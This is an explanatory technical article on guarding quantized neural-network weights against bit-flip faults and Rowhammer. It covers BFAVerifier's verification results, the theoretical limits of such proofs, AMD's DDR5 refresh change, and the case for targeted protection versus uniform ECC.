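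BFAVerifier replaces a weight with ranges of values that cover every possible fault. In 4-bit storage, for example, −1 is 1111, and a single flip can turn it into 7, −5, −3 or −2. The tool uses one range from −5 to −2 and another containing only 7, and calculates the outputs that each range could produce. If the correct class always scores highest, every fault in the range is harmless. If not, the tool splits the range and tries again, because the failure may come from a value that no flip can produce, such as −4.

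When the range method fails, BFAVerifier translates the problem into equations, inequalities and yes-or-no choices for a general-purpose solver, which either proves that no harmful fault exists or finds one. On 8-bit networks, the range method took about 15 hours of GPU time, compared with 488 hours for the naive method.

The table gives the results of checks that covered every weight and bias. Each task combines one network with one input or safety property and a maximum number of flips. The ACAS Xu networks advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions, and the others classify handwritten digits.

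| Networks | Weights and biases | Tasks | Proved safe | Harmful flip found | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six small networks, 8-bit, one flip | 8,000–52,000 | 120 | 51 | 69 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu, 8-bit, up to four flips | about 13,000 | 165 | 14 | 133 | 18 |
| Three hidden layers of 100 | 110,000 | 360 | 316 | 10 | 34 |
| Five hidden layers of 100 | 130,000 | 360 | 296 | 10 | 54 |

(For the network with three hidden layers, the paper lists 360 solved tasks, but its separate counts add up to 326.)

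Zhang and colleagues count a task as solved whether BFAVerifier proves safety or finds a harmful flip. It solved 147 of the 165 ACAS Xu tasks, and in 133 of them a fault in a single weight or bias could break a safety property that the network had satisfied before the fault.

#### How far the proofs reach

Several microcontroller models are small enough for a full check, but all the tested networks were fully connected, and many edge models use convolutions. Networks designed for phones are much too large. The researchers ran the range method on networks with up to 6.1 million weights and biases, but they checked only a random sample of them. In the largest network, they checked about 1,100, or 0.02%, which can't rule out harmful flips in the rest.

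Each proof also covers only one input, or one input with small changes to its pixels. For the two networks with 100 neurons per layer, the range calculation for one unaltered picture took about 12 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor. Checking 10,000 pictures at that speed would take 84 days.

The proofs cover up to four flips in a single weight or bias, but not an attacker who can change two weights. A network with 130,000 weights and biases has 8.4 billion pairs of them. Most of the attacks that ruin larger networks combine flips in several weights.

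The tool also doesn't fully match the number formats on INT8 devices. It models biases with the same number of bits as weights, and it doesn't cover bit flips in scale factors. A maker would have to extend the tool to handle 32-bit biases and scale factors, or protect all of those values and use the proof only for the weights.

Even so, verification can produce a better list of weights to guard than a ranking can. If the device protects every weight and bias that the tool couldn't prove safe, a fault in any single unguarded one can't change the answer on the tested inputs. Zhang and colleagues suggest this might mean guarding as little as 0.01% of a network. That figure could grow quickly, because each input has its own list and the device has to guard every weight that appears on any list. Flagged weights were more common in the early layers of the ACAS Xu networks, but in the middle layers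 of the small digit classifiers.

### Why several uncertain weights are much harder

The difficulty comes from multiplying unknown numbers. Suppose an input of 2 passes through a weight of 3 and then through a weight w that may be faulty. The output is 6w, which is easy to analyse because doubling w doubles the output. If both weights could be faulty, the output is 2w<sub>1</sub>w<sub>2</sub>, a product of two unknowns, and each further layer adds another factor. Most verification tools rely on formulas without such products.

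*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) proves that uncertainty about a network's weights can make the network much harder to verify. If a network only multiplies and adds, the standard verification problems can be solved in polynomial time, so the work grows at a manageable rate with the network's size. If the weights are uncertain, verification becomes as hard as deciding whether a given system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. That problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, a class that includes many famously difficult problems, and most researchers believe it is harder. The result holds even if each weight can vary only within a very narrow range.

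Wurm's theorem concerns the hardest possible networks, with weights that vary continuously, whereas a bit flip can change a weight to only a few values. So the theorem doesn't rule out a practical check for a particular INT8 model with a few flips. But it makes it unlikely that more computing power alone will extend the existing tools to many faulty weights.

Simpler bounds can cover small errors. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) gives formulas for the smallest change in the weights that can alter a prediction. Suppose such a formula shows that no change below 0.1 can alter the prediction for a given input, and one integer step changes a weight by 0.01. A single flip in any of the lowest four bits changes a weight by at most 0.08, so it is provably harmless for that input. A sign flip changes the weight by 1.28, which exceeds the bound, so the formula can't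 be used to show that it is harmless. This analysis could justify leaving low-order bits unguarded, but it can't replace protection for the high-order ones.

### AMD's change to DDR5 memory

A designer can also reduce the number of faults instead of guarding particular weights. AMD did this for Rowhammer by changing how its desktop processors refresh DDR5 memory. News reports in October 2026 said that AMD had slowed users' memory with this change to stop a hypothetical attack.

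The attack works on real hardware. *Phoenix* reports bit flips in all 15 DDR5 modules that researchers from ETH Zürich and Google tested, and an exploit that took full control of a computer with default settings in as little as 109 seconds. According to Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities*, all the modules came from SK Hynix, and the researchers used one AMD platform.

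AMD began responding to the attack well before October 2026. Its bulletin list, *Security is a Priority*, dates its notice about the attack to 15 September 2025, with an update in February 2026. Arghire, covering the attack's disclosure for SecurityWeek, reported that AMD had released firmware updates for client machines the week before. A new default later drew complaints. Antipov (2026) reports in *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки* that recent firmware replaces the normal setting with one called Mixed Refresh Mode. Wccftech traces the new default to versions 1.2.8.0 and later of AMD's firmware package.

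No published measurement shows how much AMD's new mode slows a computer. The 8.4% figure often reported with the story comes from Phoenix, which tested a different remedy. Tripling the refresh rate stopped the attack but slowed a standard set of processor benchmarks by 8.4%. Antipov warns against applying that figure to AMD's mode, which changes the refresh pattern in another way.

Those who object to the new default point out that no attacks have been confirmed outside the laboratory, while some users have had crashes and failed start-ups. Memory that users had tuned by hand is most at risk, because the new mode uses timing settings that the old one didn't use. Users can switch back, but then they lose the extra protection. In AMD's favour, the attack worked on every module tested, and a firmware setting can protect existing computers. The main weakness in AMD's case is the lack of public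 evidence that the new mode works. Tom's Hardware reported that the researchers hadn't been able to verify AMD's fix when they published. The researchers favour counters in the memory chip that track how often each row is accessed, which they expect to stop Rowhammer completely.

An edge designer considering a similar change needs to measure, on the actual device, how many bit flips remain and how much longer an inference takes. Desktop results are a poor substitute, especially if most of the inference time is spent waiting for weights to load.

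### Targeted protection or ECC on everything?

The argument for targeted protection starts with overhead. Geissler and colleagues say that designers usually reserve ECC for selected critical memory because of the computing and chip area it needs. In the worked example, protecting the top two bits takes about 31 KB, while protecting everything takes 125 KB. On a microcontroller with little free memory, this difference could determine whether the model fits. The memory saving disappears on chips that reserve a fixed share of DRAM for check bits, and it shrinks if the device needs a long list of scattered weights.

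Supporters of targeted protection can also argue that it allows a stronger code for the most important bits. *LEAN*'s code for sign bits, for example, corrects many flips per codeword but takes much less storage than ordinary SECDED on every bit. This can be a very good use of storage against random errors. It works against an attacker only if flipping the unprotected bits can't cause serious harm, and in MobileNet-V2 it still could.

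Uniform ECC is much easier to justify to an assessor. The designer needs the memory's error rate and the properties of the code, but doesn't have to prove which bits are critical. A new model doesn't require a new ranking of bits, and if the protected memory includes the biases, scale factors and program, the same code covers them too. However, uniform ECC uses extra storage and traffic to protect bits that hardly matter. This is a weak objection if the chip already has ECC and the model still meets its deadlines, but a strong one on a chip such as the RT1170, where protecting external memory takes as much space as the data itself.

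Uniform ECC's value against attackers is more disputed. In 2024, AMD responded to an earlier Rowhammer attack with recommendations that included ECC memory and faster refresh. In its notice about *GPUHammer*, AMD says that ECC on its graphics cards will correct the flips or report them. That is a fair description for one or two flips in a codeword, but GPUThor produced a triple flip that a rival's ECC corrected wrongly. The type of ECC also matters. The Hacker News' *Phoenix RowHammer Attack Bypasses Advanced DDR5 Memory Protections in 109 Seconds* (2025) quotes the ETH Zürich team as saying that on-die ECC, which works inside the memory chip, doesn't stop Rowhammer. "ECC" on a DDR5 data sheet may mean only on-die ECC.

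For accidental errors, uniform ECC is the safer choice whenever the device has room for it, because the case for it doesn't depend on ranking the weights correctly. Targeted protection is easier to defend when full ECC won't fit and the maker has tested the exact model thoroughly. A device could also combine the two by putting ECC on all its weights and checking the most critical ones after every inference, which would catch some of the flips that the code missed or corrected wrongly.
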